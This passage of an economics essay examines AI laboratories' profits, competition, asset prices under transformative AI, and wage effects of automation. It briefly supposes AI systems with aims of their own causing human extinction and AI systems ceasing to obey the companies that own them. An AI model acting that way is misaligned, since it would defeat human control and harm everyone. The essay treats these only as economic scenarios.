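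The laboratories also have to keep training new models. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a rate that multiplies it by about 80 in five years. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare the laboratories to EMI, the British company behind the first CT scanners. The invention earned EMI's chief engineer a Nobel prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed rescuing because it had spent all its scanner revenue on keeping its lead over competitors.

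Anthropic's accounts support the comparison. More than 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. A software company can write a program once and sell it for years, but Anthropic would lose most of its sales within months if it stopped releasing new models. For this reason, OnlyCFO counts half of Anthropic's research spending as a cost of serving today's customers. By that measure, Anthropic would still have kept about 55 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of the year to pay for everything else. That is a healthy margin, and Anthropic may avoid EMI's fate, but the figure depends on OnlyCFO's arbitrary choice to count half.

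Suppliers can take the profits too. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and AI processors are on course to use 60 percent of the output of one of its most advanced production lines this year, up from 9 percent last year. Only three companies make most of the specialised memory these processors use, and one of them, Samsung, reported a record margin of 72 percent this spring, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026). Much of that margin is rent, since Samsung would surely go on making memory for less. The shortage raised Anthropic's costs in its third quarter, when it bought $5 billion of computing power at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. Anthropic gave this as a main reason for its operating loss, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

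Customers keep some of AI's value because they do the hard work of reorganising around it. From 2009 the United States spent $27 billion on digitising hospital records, but more than ten years later doctors were spending about half their day on the records and about a quarter with patients. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that the hospitals, tax offices and factories that manage to reorganise their work around AI will earn more from it than the AI laboratories. They also expect such organisations to gain little by replacing a six-month-old model with the newest one.

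### What price competition does to builders

When several companies sell the same thing, each can win customers by charging slightly less than the others. If an AI model's answer costs one cent to produce and sells for five, a competitor will offer it for four, and another for three. The price falls until it barely covers the one cent, and nobody recovers the billions spent on training. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur argue that AI models come unusually close to meeting its conditions because they perform similarly, their makers have similar costs, and customers can switch almost for free.

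Narayanan and Kapur looked for precedents among railways, electricity, telecommunications, airlines, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. In the first four, the builders ended up with thin margins or went bankrupt, while other businesses prospered on what they had built. The exceptions are cloud computing, which made leaving expensive for its customers, and chip manufacturing, where TSMC has very little competition. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies expanded their capacity 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and shareholders lost about $2 trillion. Railways, however, earned good returns for decades at first, and American railway investments returned about 15 percent a year until 1860.

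Their calculation for AI is probably much too pessimistic. It assumes that companies invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion by the early 2030s, keep 5 percent of revenue as profit and must recover the investment within five years. Companies would then need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year, and the larger figure is about a quarter of the world's output. But net profit is normally what remains after a company has deducted the wear on its equipment, so the calculation counts the cost of the data centres twice. With the method used for the table above, companies would need about $1.1 trillion to $2.1 trillion a year after running costs, which is still five to eleven times what they need for this year's purchases.

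Investors once seemed to agree that competition would limit profits. Smith (2025), in *Who will actually profit from the AI boom?*, observed that the shares of large AI-related companies were only moderately expensive relative to earnings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were together worth less than $1 trillion. He concluded that investors remembered that companies compete, which popular stories about all-powerful AI owners had left out. As companies build more capital, each new piece of it earns less.

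Smith's economic argument still holds, but share prices now support it less. Anthropic alone is now worth far more than all three laboratories together were then, and investors valued OpenAI at about $1.25 trillion in its last funding round. Investors may have found good reasons to expect larger profits, or they may be repeating the mistake of the telecommunications boom.

### How a laboratory could keep more

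A laboratory whose AI improves itself could escape this competition. Suppose it starts four months ahead of its rivals and its AI doubles its research speed while theirs stays the same. After a year, it will have done two years' work at the old pace, and its lead will have grown to sixteen months of such work. Its rivals could no longer offer a similar model for less, so it could charge customers according to what the work was worth. thezvi describes this as Anthropic's core business plan, and the filing warns that the company will lose to its competitors if the plan fails.

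The potential revenue is very large. Anthropic estimates that the world's knowledge work was worth more than $40 trillion in 2025. If one company's AI did a tenth of that work and charged a tenth of what people had been paid for it, the company would take in $400 billion a year. Self-improvement could also make research cheaper, which would remove one of the main doubts about Anthropic's margins. Even Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that a company's lead might reinforce itself in some areas, such as programming, much as Google's search engine improved because more people used it.

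But the leader would have to sell its model to earn anything from it, and competitors who bought access could train their own models on its answers, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic disclosed that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue this year came from companies that broke its terms of use, which OnlyCFO takes to be mainly distillation. If the leader withheld its best model to protect its lead, it would lose the sales. Its rivals are automating their research too, and the figures in the previous section don't show that any laboratory has a self-sustaining advantage. Narayanan and Kapur consider it highly implausible that one laboratory will suddenly pull far ahead of the others, and they point out that investors need a plan in case none does.

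They think a more likely way out is to sell finished products and services instead of access to a model. An AI that had worked with every team in a company for two years would know its customers, its procedures and the reasons behind old decisions, so replacing it would be like dismissing the whole office at once. Anthropic launched a product of this kind, Claude Tag, in June. Staff may also forget how to do the work themselves, or get so used to one system that they resist another. Long contracts and prepaid credit also make it harder to leave. Sellers of business software have used such methods for decades to keep 75 percent or more of their revenue after paying the direct costs of serving customers.

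Some early figures point this way. In the third quarter, more than half of the customers that had spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in a year used one of the company's applications as well as direct access to its models, up from about 30 percent at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that existing customers were spending 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as a year before, while the filing put the figure at about nine times.

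Such growth shows that customers want the product, but it doesn't show that they are unable to switch to another. Buyers of business software know these methods, and before they sign a contract they can demand the right to take their data elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic also have to compete with Microsoft and Google, which can add AI to office programs that companies already pay for.

The low-price competitors could also fall behind. A reader who had co-written a European proposal for public AI research replied to Garicano and Saa-Requejo that Chinese open models were falling further behind. The reader cited a test by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and argued that Chinese companies' own results made their models look better than they were. If so, the most that leading companies can charge is rising. But Epoch AI estimates that open models are only about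 four months behind on average, according to TechCentral.ie.

Customers' behavior is more informative than either estimate. Vercel, which routes software developers' requests to many different AI models, reported that open models handled more than half of the text in August, up from 13 percent in April. Yet Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the money. Customers apparently use cheap models for routine work and pay a large premium for the best model when the task is hard. Having the best model therefore brings in extra revenue, at least for now, but whether that is enough to repay investors depends on how much it costs to stay ahead.

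### Would one company end up with the whole market?

If a single laboratory won, its investors would do well at its customers' expense. Some legal scholars, notably Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, think that AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. For example, if training a model costs $10 billion and answering a question costs almost nothing, two competing companies spend $20 billion to do what one could do for $10 billion. The leader could also use data from its many users to improve its model and attract still more users, until nobody could catch up.

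Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, dispute both steps. Training the best model is very expensive, but training an equally good one six months later is cheap. One reason is that each further gain in ability takes many times more computing power. If each step requires ten times as much, a model one step behind costs a tenth as much to train. Better training methods then reduce the cost further. As for users' data, laboratories now improve their models mainly by having them practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. Good problems come from engineers, so a company doesn't need a billion users to get them.

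The essay is persuasive about monopoly, but its argument doesn't imply that being six months late is harmless. Anthropic earns more than 80 percent of its revenue from models less than six months old. Fast followers push the leaders to keep improving, but the leaders still take most of the money. The essay also covers only models, not chips or cloud computing, where a few companies have much stronger positions.

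Market power affects whole countries as well as single customers. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that buys its AI from a single foreign supplier. In an invented example of the mechanism, a firm replaces a clerk it pays $100 a day with an AI service that costs $95. Many other firms do the same, and their former clerks crowd into the remaining jobs, where the first clerk now earns $70. The firm gains $5 a day and the clerk loses $30, so the country loses $25.

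If competition lowers the AI's price to $20, the firm saves $80, the clerk still loses $30, and the country gains $50. In this example, the country loses whenever the AI costs more than the clerk can earn elsewhere. The firm ignores her lower wage and the money that leaves the country because both are externalities.

In the full model, the supplier can charge for each use of AI and for access to it. The usage charge makes products more expensive. The access charge is a fixed cost, so fewer firms can afford to enter the market and customers have less choice. A government that limits only one of the charges may achieve little, because the supplier can raise the other. Workers who lose their jobs to AI can be hurt again when its price goes up, because the things they buy become more expensive. The higher price doesn't bring their jobs back as long as AI remains even slightly cheaper than people.

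The loss in this model depends on a single foreign supplier and on poor alternative jobs. Today at least three companies sell leading AI models, and open ones are available, so most countries that import AI are closer to the case with the $20 service. Athey and Scott Morton add that the model can apply to a country with its own AI companies, if their profits go to a few owners and don't circulate through the rest of the economy.

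### Good for users or good for investors

Suppose the AI running on this year's $730 billion of equipment is worth $500 billion a year to its users and costs $100 billion a year to run. That leaves $400 billion a year for the companies and users to share. If the companies can charge $400 billion, they keep $300 billion after running costs, and users are $100 billion better off. If they charge $293 billion, they keep just the $193 billion a year they need for a 10 percent return over five years, and users gain $207 billion. If competition pushes the charge down to $150 billion, the companies keep $50 billion a year and never recover most of their money, while users gain $350 billion.

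Greater competition hurts investors and helps users, at least until someone has to pay for the next generation of equipment. Goldstein and Salib argue that a little market power may benefit customers in the long run because companies wouldn't invest in new models without some hope of profit, which is also why governments grant patents. They also sketch a future in which AI companies have huge revenues and very thin margins. A margin of 5 percent on annual sales of $4 trillion would still be $200 billion a year, so investors could do well in a competitive market if it grew to many times its present size before today's processors wore out.

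## What would a share in an AI company be worth after the transition?

A share is a claim on a company's future dividends, the part of its profit that it pays out to its owners. The share's price depends on how large people expect those dividends to be and on how much they value money that arrives later. A technology that makes everyone richer can lower how much they value later money, so an investor who correctly predicts that AI companies will keep large profits despite competition can still lose money.

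### How faster growth can lower share prices

Economists often estimate the discount rate with the Ramsey rule, after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the yearly return above inflation that people require to give up money now for money later. ρ (rho) is their impatience, g is the growth rate of their consumption, and γ (gamma) is the curvature, or how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to them as they consume more.

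Suppose ρ is 1 percent and γ is 2. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, an extra dollar next year does people about 4 percent less good than a dollar now, because they will be richer. They want a return of 4 percent to make up for that and another 1 percent for waiting, so r is 5 percent. If consumption grows by 18 percent a year, r is 37 percent.

A share whose dividend grows as fast as the economy is worth 1/(r − g) times that dividend. At 2 percent growth that is 1/0.03, or 33 times, and at 18 percent growth it is 1/0.19, or about 5 times. A share that pays $3 a year therefore costs $100 in the slow economy and $16 in the fast one. Someone who bought it for $100 because she foresaw the boom would lose 84 percent once everyone else foresaw it too. If she kept the share, after about eleven years it would be back at $100 and would pay more than $18 a year.

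An AI company's dividends could grow much faster than the economy. The share in the example would keep its price if its dividend jumped from $3 to $19. One successful company might achieve that more than sixfold increase, but companies as a whole could not. Owners of capital receive about 40 percent of American income today, so even if they received all of it, their portion would be only two and a half times as large.

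The result also depends on the curvature.

| Curvature (γ) | Price at 2% growth | Price at 18% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 111 times the dividend | 1,000 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 33 times | 5 times |
| 10 | 5 times | 0.6 times |

At a curvature of 1, faster growth raises future dividends and the discount rate equally, and the price stays the same. Below 1, the dividends win and share prices rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, note that economists who study whole economies often assume a figure above 1, while those who study share prices typically assume one below it. They also cite a study of mortgage borrowers that implies a curvature of 10. (One sentence in their paper states the condition the wrong way round, but the mortgage example fits the formula.)

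Higher interest rates would hurt builders as well as shareholders. If the owners of this year's $730 billion of equipment required a return of 37 percent instead of 10, the equipment would have to earn $341 billion a year after running costs instead of $193 billion.

### Why growth and extinction both raise interest rates

Chow and his co-authors think that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are a better guide than share prices to what investors expect from AI. They consider two extreme outcomes, one in which AI does what people want and the world economy grows by more than 30 percent a year, and another in which AI has aims of its own and humanity dies out. The first would be good for AI companies' profits and the second would make their shares worthless, so share prices could move either way. But expecting either outcome would give people less reason to save, so lenders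 would demand higher rates.

With a curvature of 1 and impatience of 1 percent, growth of 1 percent a year implies a real interest rate of 2 percent, which is close to normal for a rich country. Growth of 30 percent implies a rate of 31 percent. The risk of extinction works like extra impatience: if people think there is a 3 percent chance each year that nobody will be alive to collect a debt, they want about 3 percentage points more interest.

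The evidence on growth comes from inflation-linked government bonds, which pay a fixed rate on top of inflation, and from forecasters' surveys covering 89 countries. Chow and colleagues find that real interest rates rise by about half a point on average when expected growth rises by one percentage point, though expected growth explains at most a tenth of the changes in rates. The half-point estimate implies a curvature of about 0.5, which would mean that faster growth raises share prices, but it is weak evidence for that conclusion. Errors in the data tend to shrink such estimates, and the forecasts usually moved by a fraction of a point, so they provide little evidence about a jump from 2 to 18 percent.

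The best available evidence on how extinction risk affects behaviour comes from people whose own life expectancy changed. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A risk to everyone might affect behaviour less. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of extinction still has a 90 percent chance of having to repay any debts.

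The argument about growth has two weak points. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Having more of the same goods makes an extra dollar less useful, but having new goods may not. Someone with ten times as much bread would want little more of it, but might pay a fortune for a drug that added twenty healthy years. People who mainly want to keep up with their neighbours would also have no reason to save less if everyone got rich together. Chow and colleagues acknowledge both cases.

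Uncertainty also pushes rates down, because people save in case things go badly. With a curvature of 2 and expected growth of 18 percent, a standard deviation of 18 percentage points in growth lowers the required rate from 37 percent to about 30.5 percent. The effect is larger for people who think AI will take their jobs, since they may save more even while the economy booms.

### Real interest rates in late 2026

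In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues argued that the low long-term rates of the time meant either that transformative AI was unlikely for another 30 to 50 years or that markets were badly wrong. Rates have risen since. Ten-year inflation-linked American bonds yielded 1.843 percent above inflation at an auction in November 2025 (Enna (2025), *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*). A year later they yielded 2.903 percent, the highest at such an auction since July 2002 (*US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026)). By 6 December the figure was 2.95 percent (Lange (2026), *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). Thirty-year bonds yielded 3.19 percent in late November (*US-Anleihen* (2026)).

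These rates are far below 31 percent, but investors could take transformative AI seriously without pushing them that high. Suppose buyers of a ten-year bond start to believe there is a 10 percent chance that, when it pays out, they will be either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. They will pay at most 10 percent less for the bond, which raises its yearly yield by only about one percentage point. A 50 percent chance would add up to seven points. The rise over the past year is about as large as a new 10 percent chance would cause. If investors thought either outcome was likely within ten years, rates would probably be well above 3 percent.

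The rise also has more ordinary explanations. Investors expect the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to raise its interest rate in December to fight inflation. AI may contribute to the rise through current spending rather than expected future wealth. A later article with the same title, *US-Anleihen*, reports the view of the bank's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, that building data centres is pushing up demand and prices. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* attributes higher yields to technology companies' heavy borrowing.

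Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, not AI, for keeping long-term interest rates high. When AI shares fell in early November on fears of stricter rules for data centres, the market's rate for ten-year loans starting in ten years did not fall with them. Brooks argues that it should have fallen if AI had been holding it up. But the evidence covers only one week, and a surprisingly strong jobs report pushed rates up that week.

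A longer test also points away from AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which the predicted date for general AI on a public forecasting site moved earlier. The pattern is similar when any one release is excluded.

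So good news about AI goes with lower interest rates, the opposite of what Chow and his co-authors predict. In a simple model with a curvature of 2, each release would have lowered investors' expectations of annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or almost 1.5 points after all 30. It is hard to believe that better AI lowered growth expectations that much. The model could also explain the lower rates if each release made extreme outcomes such as extinction seem less likely, but those changes would have to be even larger.

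Andrews and Farboodi discuss three other explanations. AI's gains may go to wealthy people who save most of their income, and their savings may push interest rates down. Faster growth might make American government debt safer, but the price of insurance against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts against this idea. Or people who hold safe bonds may expect AI to make them poorer even as the economy grows. They would then have a reason to buy AI shares too.

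### AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a household that fears AI will take away part of its income. The household can buy shares on the stock market, but not founders' stakes or shares in companies that are private or don't exist yet. Each year there is a small chance of a sudden leap in AI, which Chen calls a singularity. In the main example, the leap raises total output by 50 percent and halves the household's share of it. A household that consumed 100 before the leap would then consume half of 150, or 75, a fall of 25 percent.

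Shares in publicly traded AI companies partly offset the household's loss. These companies pay 15 percent of all dividends before the transition and 32 percent after it. Their dividends rise to 3.2 times the old level, while other companies' dividends rise to only 1.2 times. The money also arrives when the household needs it most. With the utility curvature of 4 that Chen assumes, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption.

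| Yearly chance of a leap | Leaps that cause extinction | Price of AI shares | Price of other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 10.4 times the dividend | 9.8 times | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | None | 15.5 times | 11.1 times | 1.4 |
| 1% | None | 26.5 times | 13.3 times | 2.0 |
| 1% | One in five | 20.5 times | 12.0 times | 1.7 |

If there were no chance of a leap, AI shares and other shares would both cost about 9.5 times their dividend. A 1 percent chance of a leap each year makes AI shares twice as expensive as the others. Extinction risk narrows the gap because investors who die can't benefit from the insurance that AI shares provide.

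In the Ramsey example, people expect to be richer, so they care less about future dividends. Chen's household expects to be poorer if AI succeeds, so it pays extra for AI shares, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. At that high price, the household gets a dividend of only 3.8 percent a year on AI shares, compared with 7.5 percent on other shares, and it still loses a quarter of its consumption if the leap comes.

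Real share prices don't settle whether this is happening. Chen points out that the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, has risen about 50 percent more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, but that could simply be because investors expect technology profits to grow faster. Anthropic went public in November, so ordinary investors can now buy one of the stakes that are out of their reach in the model, but only at a price that already reflects expectations of years of rapid growth.

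The lack of insurance could also turn people against AI that would benefit the economy as a whole. In a second example, 70 percent of the leaps that people survive more than double the household's consumption, and 30 percent cut it by a quarter. The household can stop AI by giving up 1 percent of its consumption forever. With a curvature of 10, it does so, because losing a quarter of its consumption hurts about twelve times as much as unlimited wealth would help. If the household could buy a stake in every AI company, it would share in the 50 percent rise in output in either case and would let AI go ahead.

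That choice is rational, but it depends heavily on the curvature. With a curvature of 4, the figure used for the share prices above, the expected gain from a leap is about one and a half times the expected loss, and the household would accept AI. Chen also admits that the general result is incorrect as written and holds only without extinction risk. The numerical example includes a small extinction risk, but removing it makes the household more eager to stop AI, because the model scores extinction as slightly better than any life.

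AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude wrote all of the paper except the preface and most of an appendix. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied the outline and the tests the paper had to pass, chose the best of five drafts, and corrected a few errors by hand. The agents assigned to check for errors missed the one about extinction.

### Would the owners still get paid?

An AI share works as insurance only if it still pays after the transition. If buyers were certain that the government would then seize the AI companies, their shares would be worth 8.6 times the dividend under Chen's formula, instead of 26.5. Two thirds of the price therefore depends on buyers expecting to keep their claim in a world very different from today's.

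A distant seizure matters much less in the fast economy of the Ramsey example, because half of a share's value comes from roughly the next four years of dividends, compared with about 23 years in the slow economy. An investor who expects steady, very fast growth can therefore almost ignore what a government might do in 2050, but an investor who buys AI shares as protection against a sudden leap can't ignore it.

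Chow and colleagues consider it plausible that a government would nationalise a company that had built transformative AI, or at least try to. A milder possibility is heavy taxation, which could be very tempting. Chen gives an example in which output rises tenfold while the household's consumption halves. A 30 percent tax on the AI owners' consumption would leave the household with 3.5 times its original consumption, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the money. The owners would still consume more than 20 times as much as before, but an investor who had priced the shares assuming no new taxes would have paid too much.

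Owners can also lose part of their claim without government involvement. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has 100 shares and needs another $100 billion for data centres. If it sells 100 new shares at the full price of $1 billion each, an old share is still worth $1 billion, because it is now one of 200 in a company worth $200 billion. If investors will pay only half that price, the company has to issue 200 new shares, and each old one is worth $667 million. This is called dilution, and it is a particular danger for AI laboratories because they need so much money to keep up with one another.

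A shareholder's legal rights may also give her little say over the company. In 2023 Anthropic created a trust whose members had no financial stake in the company but could eventually choose most of its directors. She would lose even more control if AI systems stopped obeying the company itself. Her shares could then lose their value, because they are worth something only while courts, managers and machines act on the record of who owns them.

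OpenAI raised some of these doubts with its own investors. When it began taking their money in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit that controlled the company. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor expected a 1 percent chance of getting back 1,000 times the money and a 99 percent chance of getting nothing, the cap reduced the average return from ten times the investment to the original $10 million.

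The company also advised investors to view their contribution "in the spirit of a donation". It warned that it would be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. Part of this warning follows from the Ramsey rule, because another dollar matters little to people who are very rich. Money would still matter for buying whatever stayed scarce. Chow and colleagues suggest that land prices could soar if AI could replace workers but not land, although higher interest rates would limit the rise.

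In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent and kept the power to appoint the directors. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. Investors' gains no longer had a fixed limit, but the Foundation would receive more shares if the price rose more than tenfold over 15 years, which would reduce the percentage of the company that investors owned.

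## What would happen to people who live by their wages?

Most people own few or no shares and live on their wages. An employer will pay a worker up to the value of what she adds, but no more than a machine would cost to do the same work. AI can raise wages by making workers more productive, but it can also lower them by making workers cheaper to replace.

### The machine's price caps the wage

Suppose insurers pay claims clerks $30 an hour, and an AI system could do an hour's worth of the same work for $50. No insurer buys it. Then computing gets cheaper and the AI's price drops to $20. Insurers now have no reason to pay a clerk more than $20 for an hour of work that is no better than the AI's. If the price falls to $5, the most a clerk can earn for that hour also falls to $5.

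She doesn't have to accept $5 if she can earn $18 an hour driving a delivery van. She will leave once the cap falls below $18, and the insurer will then use only AI. The cap applies to the job, so how much she loses depends on whether AI also becomes cheap at driving vans and at everything else she could do.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put the gains and the losses into one equation:

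Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. With Hanson's labour exponent, α, of 0.25, 1 percent more labour raises output by about a quarter of a percent. The wage is αY/L, so as long as only people can supply labour, wages rise with output per worker. Better computers then raise wages by raising output.

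Machines intelligent enough to replace people also count as labour. Investors start building them once a machine can do a year's work for less than a year's wage, and from then on the wage can't exceed the machine's yearly cost. That cost is the machine's price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which the price is falling, because the owner's machine loses value as new ones get cheaper.

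Suppose the interest rate is 5 percent, and a machine that can do one person's job costs $100,000, a price that halves every two years. The machine has to earn about $40,000 a year to cover interest and its loss in value, so that is the most the person can earn. This limit falls to $20,000 after two years and $10,000 after four. Meanwhile, with Hanson's numbers, economic growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent.

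In a more realistic version, machines take over one type of job after another, and people keep the jobs at which their advantage is greatest. The change can still be quick. If jobs are ranked by people's advantage over machines, that advantage might be three times as large three quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up. In that case, if output per person was growing by 22 percent a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of all job types to three quarters in four years. Wages could therefore rise for decades and then fall within a few years, and the long rise would not be evidence against the fall.

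Hanson found that wages can keep rising if either people always do some jobs vastly better than machines or customers insist on having people do certain work. The model doesn't predict when the change will come. Hanson mentioned a projection from historical trends in which the world economy would double every year or two from around 2025, but growth has been nowhere near that fast.

### A race between automation and new machines

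*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines what happens to wages on the way to full automation. It divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of numbers takes very little, while walking over rough ground takes a lot. As technology improves, machines can do more of these tasks.

The table applies Korinek and Suh's formula to an economy with 100 workers and enough machines to do the work of 400 people. The number of machines stays fixed, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, which means that tasks are complements.

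| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 40% | 250 | 225 | 90% |
| 60% | 400 | 256 | 64% |
| 70% | 471 | 199 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 500 | 100 | 20% |

Early on, automation puts idle machines to use and lets people concentrate on the remaining tasks, and workers get most of the gain. Later, workers crowd into too few tasks. For example, when machines can do 80 percent of the tasks, 100 workers share the other 20 percent, or five workers per percentage point. The machines also supply the equivalent of five workers per point, so people are no scarcer than machines and earn the same as a machine that does one person's work.

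Adding machines pushes wages back up. Doubling the number of machines raises the wage from 199 to 393 when 70 percent of tasks are automated, and from 100 to 278 when 80 percent are. But if machines can do every task, doubling their number leaves the wage at 100, because an extra worker then adds only as much output as an extra machine would.

Wages depend on how fast human tasks are automated and how fast the economy can build machines. With the figures Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages grow by 2 percent a year in the long run if 1 percent of the remaining human tasks are automated each year. Faster automation increases wage growth until the rate reaches 9 percent a year, when wages grow by 18 percent a year. Beyond that rate, automation makes labor less scarce faster than new machines can make it scarce again. At 15 percent, wages grow by only 6 percent a year, and above 18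 percent they eventually collapse.

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. In one, automation continues at its historical pace, and output and wages both rise by about 2 percent a year. In another, machines can do every task within 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth settles at 18 percent a year. Their formula gives a final wage almost two thirds below the starting one. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three.

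In the fourth future, AI quickly automates a large part of all work, but a long list of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse here too, then start to recover around the ninth year, once the economy has built enough machines for workers to be scarce again. Someone who was 58 at the start would be about 67 by then, so the recovery would do little for them.

Two of the paper's extensions have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even if people always do some of the tasks. When a tenth of output goes to minerals and automation continues at its historical pace, wages peak after about ten years. But if AI also speeds up research, better technology makes everything more productive, including people. The main simulations leave this out, so they may underestimate wages after full automation.

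### What a person could still earn

Even if AI could do every job, a chip that is driving a van couldn't design a medicine at the same time. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, bases his account of wages on this tradeoff. Suppose a unit of computing power adds $1 of output an hour wherever it is used, and AI needs 20 units to match a van driver and 60 to match a surgeon. The driver then saves the economy $20 worth of computing an hour, so she earns $20 an hour, and the surgeon earns $60 for the same reason.

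Those wages stay the same however much computing power the economy adds. If the only workers are 100 drivers, their work is worth 2,000 units of computing power in total. They receive two thirds of all income when the economy has 1,000 units of computing power, 2 percent when it has 100,000, and 0.02 percent when it has 10 million. The drivers are no poorer than before, but almost all the growth goes to the owners of the computers.

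Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. By those figures, today's computers equal 1,000 to 100,000 brains, so humanity still has far more computing power. If the computers' total doubled every seven months, as the stock of AI computing power has since 2022, it would match humanity's in roughly 10 to 13 years.

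AI wouldn't necessarily take every job. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay as it is. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, crafts and customer support may be supplementary, and he suggests the work of academic economists may be too. In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people, while some supplementary work is still done only by people. Fortune (2026) reports his view that growth may not depend on many of today's jobs, which "may never be automated".

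Some jobs would survive because people do them for less than AI would cost, which limits what those jobs can pay. If AI needs $20 worth of computing to replace an hour of a receptionist's work, hotels will keep receptionists only as long as they cost less than $20 an hour.

In Hanson's model, wages keep falling as computers multiply. They don't in Restrepo's, because he assumes that each additional unit of computing power is as useful as the last, while Hanson assumes that it is less useful. Hanson's assumption fitted better for most of the history of computing, when the value of a given amount of computing fell steeply. It has fitted less well recently, as rents for older chips have been rising. In an interview with two economists, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that rents are rising because smarter AI models have given people more valuable things to do with the same chips.

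But wages would depend on software as well as chips. If a better program can match the van driver with 10 units instead of 20, her wage falls to $10, even though chips are worth as much as before. Restrepo assumes that such improvements eventually stop. So far they haven't, which is one reason AI prices have collapsed.

Restrepo expects average wages to end up higher than before AI could do everything, while in Korinek and Suh's simulation they fall by almost two thirds. In both models the final wage depends on how much output a machine adds when it does one person's work, which nobody can yet measure for machines that can do any job.

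### Three paths to 2030

Korinek and colleagues have worked out the effects on pay and jobs over the next few years in much more detail. They divide workers into two groups. The cognitive group holds the 62 percent of American jobs that are in management, the professions, sales and offices. The other group is everyone else, such as builders, cooks and drivers. In their analysis, AI affects only the cognitive group's tasks.

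A law firm's contract reviews can illustrate the extreme scenario, in which AI could do half of the economy's tasks, including contract review. Firms use AI for 60 of every 100 contracts. It reviews 54 of those alone and helps a lawyer with the other six, and in both cases the cost falls by more than half. The scenario also assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people. In the modest scenario, AI creates one new task for every two that it automates, which is close to the ratio in the American economy between 1987 and 2017.

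| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
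| Labour share (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI hardly changes workers' total earnings, but the cognitive group's total pay is 31 percent lower and the other group gains nearly the same amount of money. As the economy gets richer, people want more houses and meals, and AI in this model can't build or cook. Office workers can't easily move into those jobs either. The authors assume that when laid-off office workers look for jobs in the other group, their search is only 4 percent as effective as that of workers already in it, compared with 17 percent in normal times. Builders and cooks therefore stay scarce, and their pay rises.

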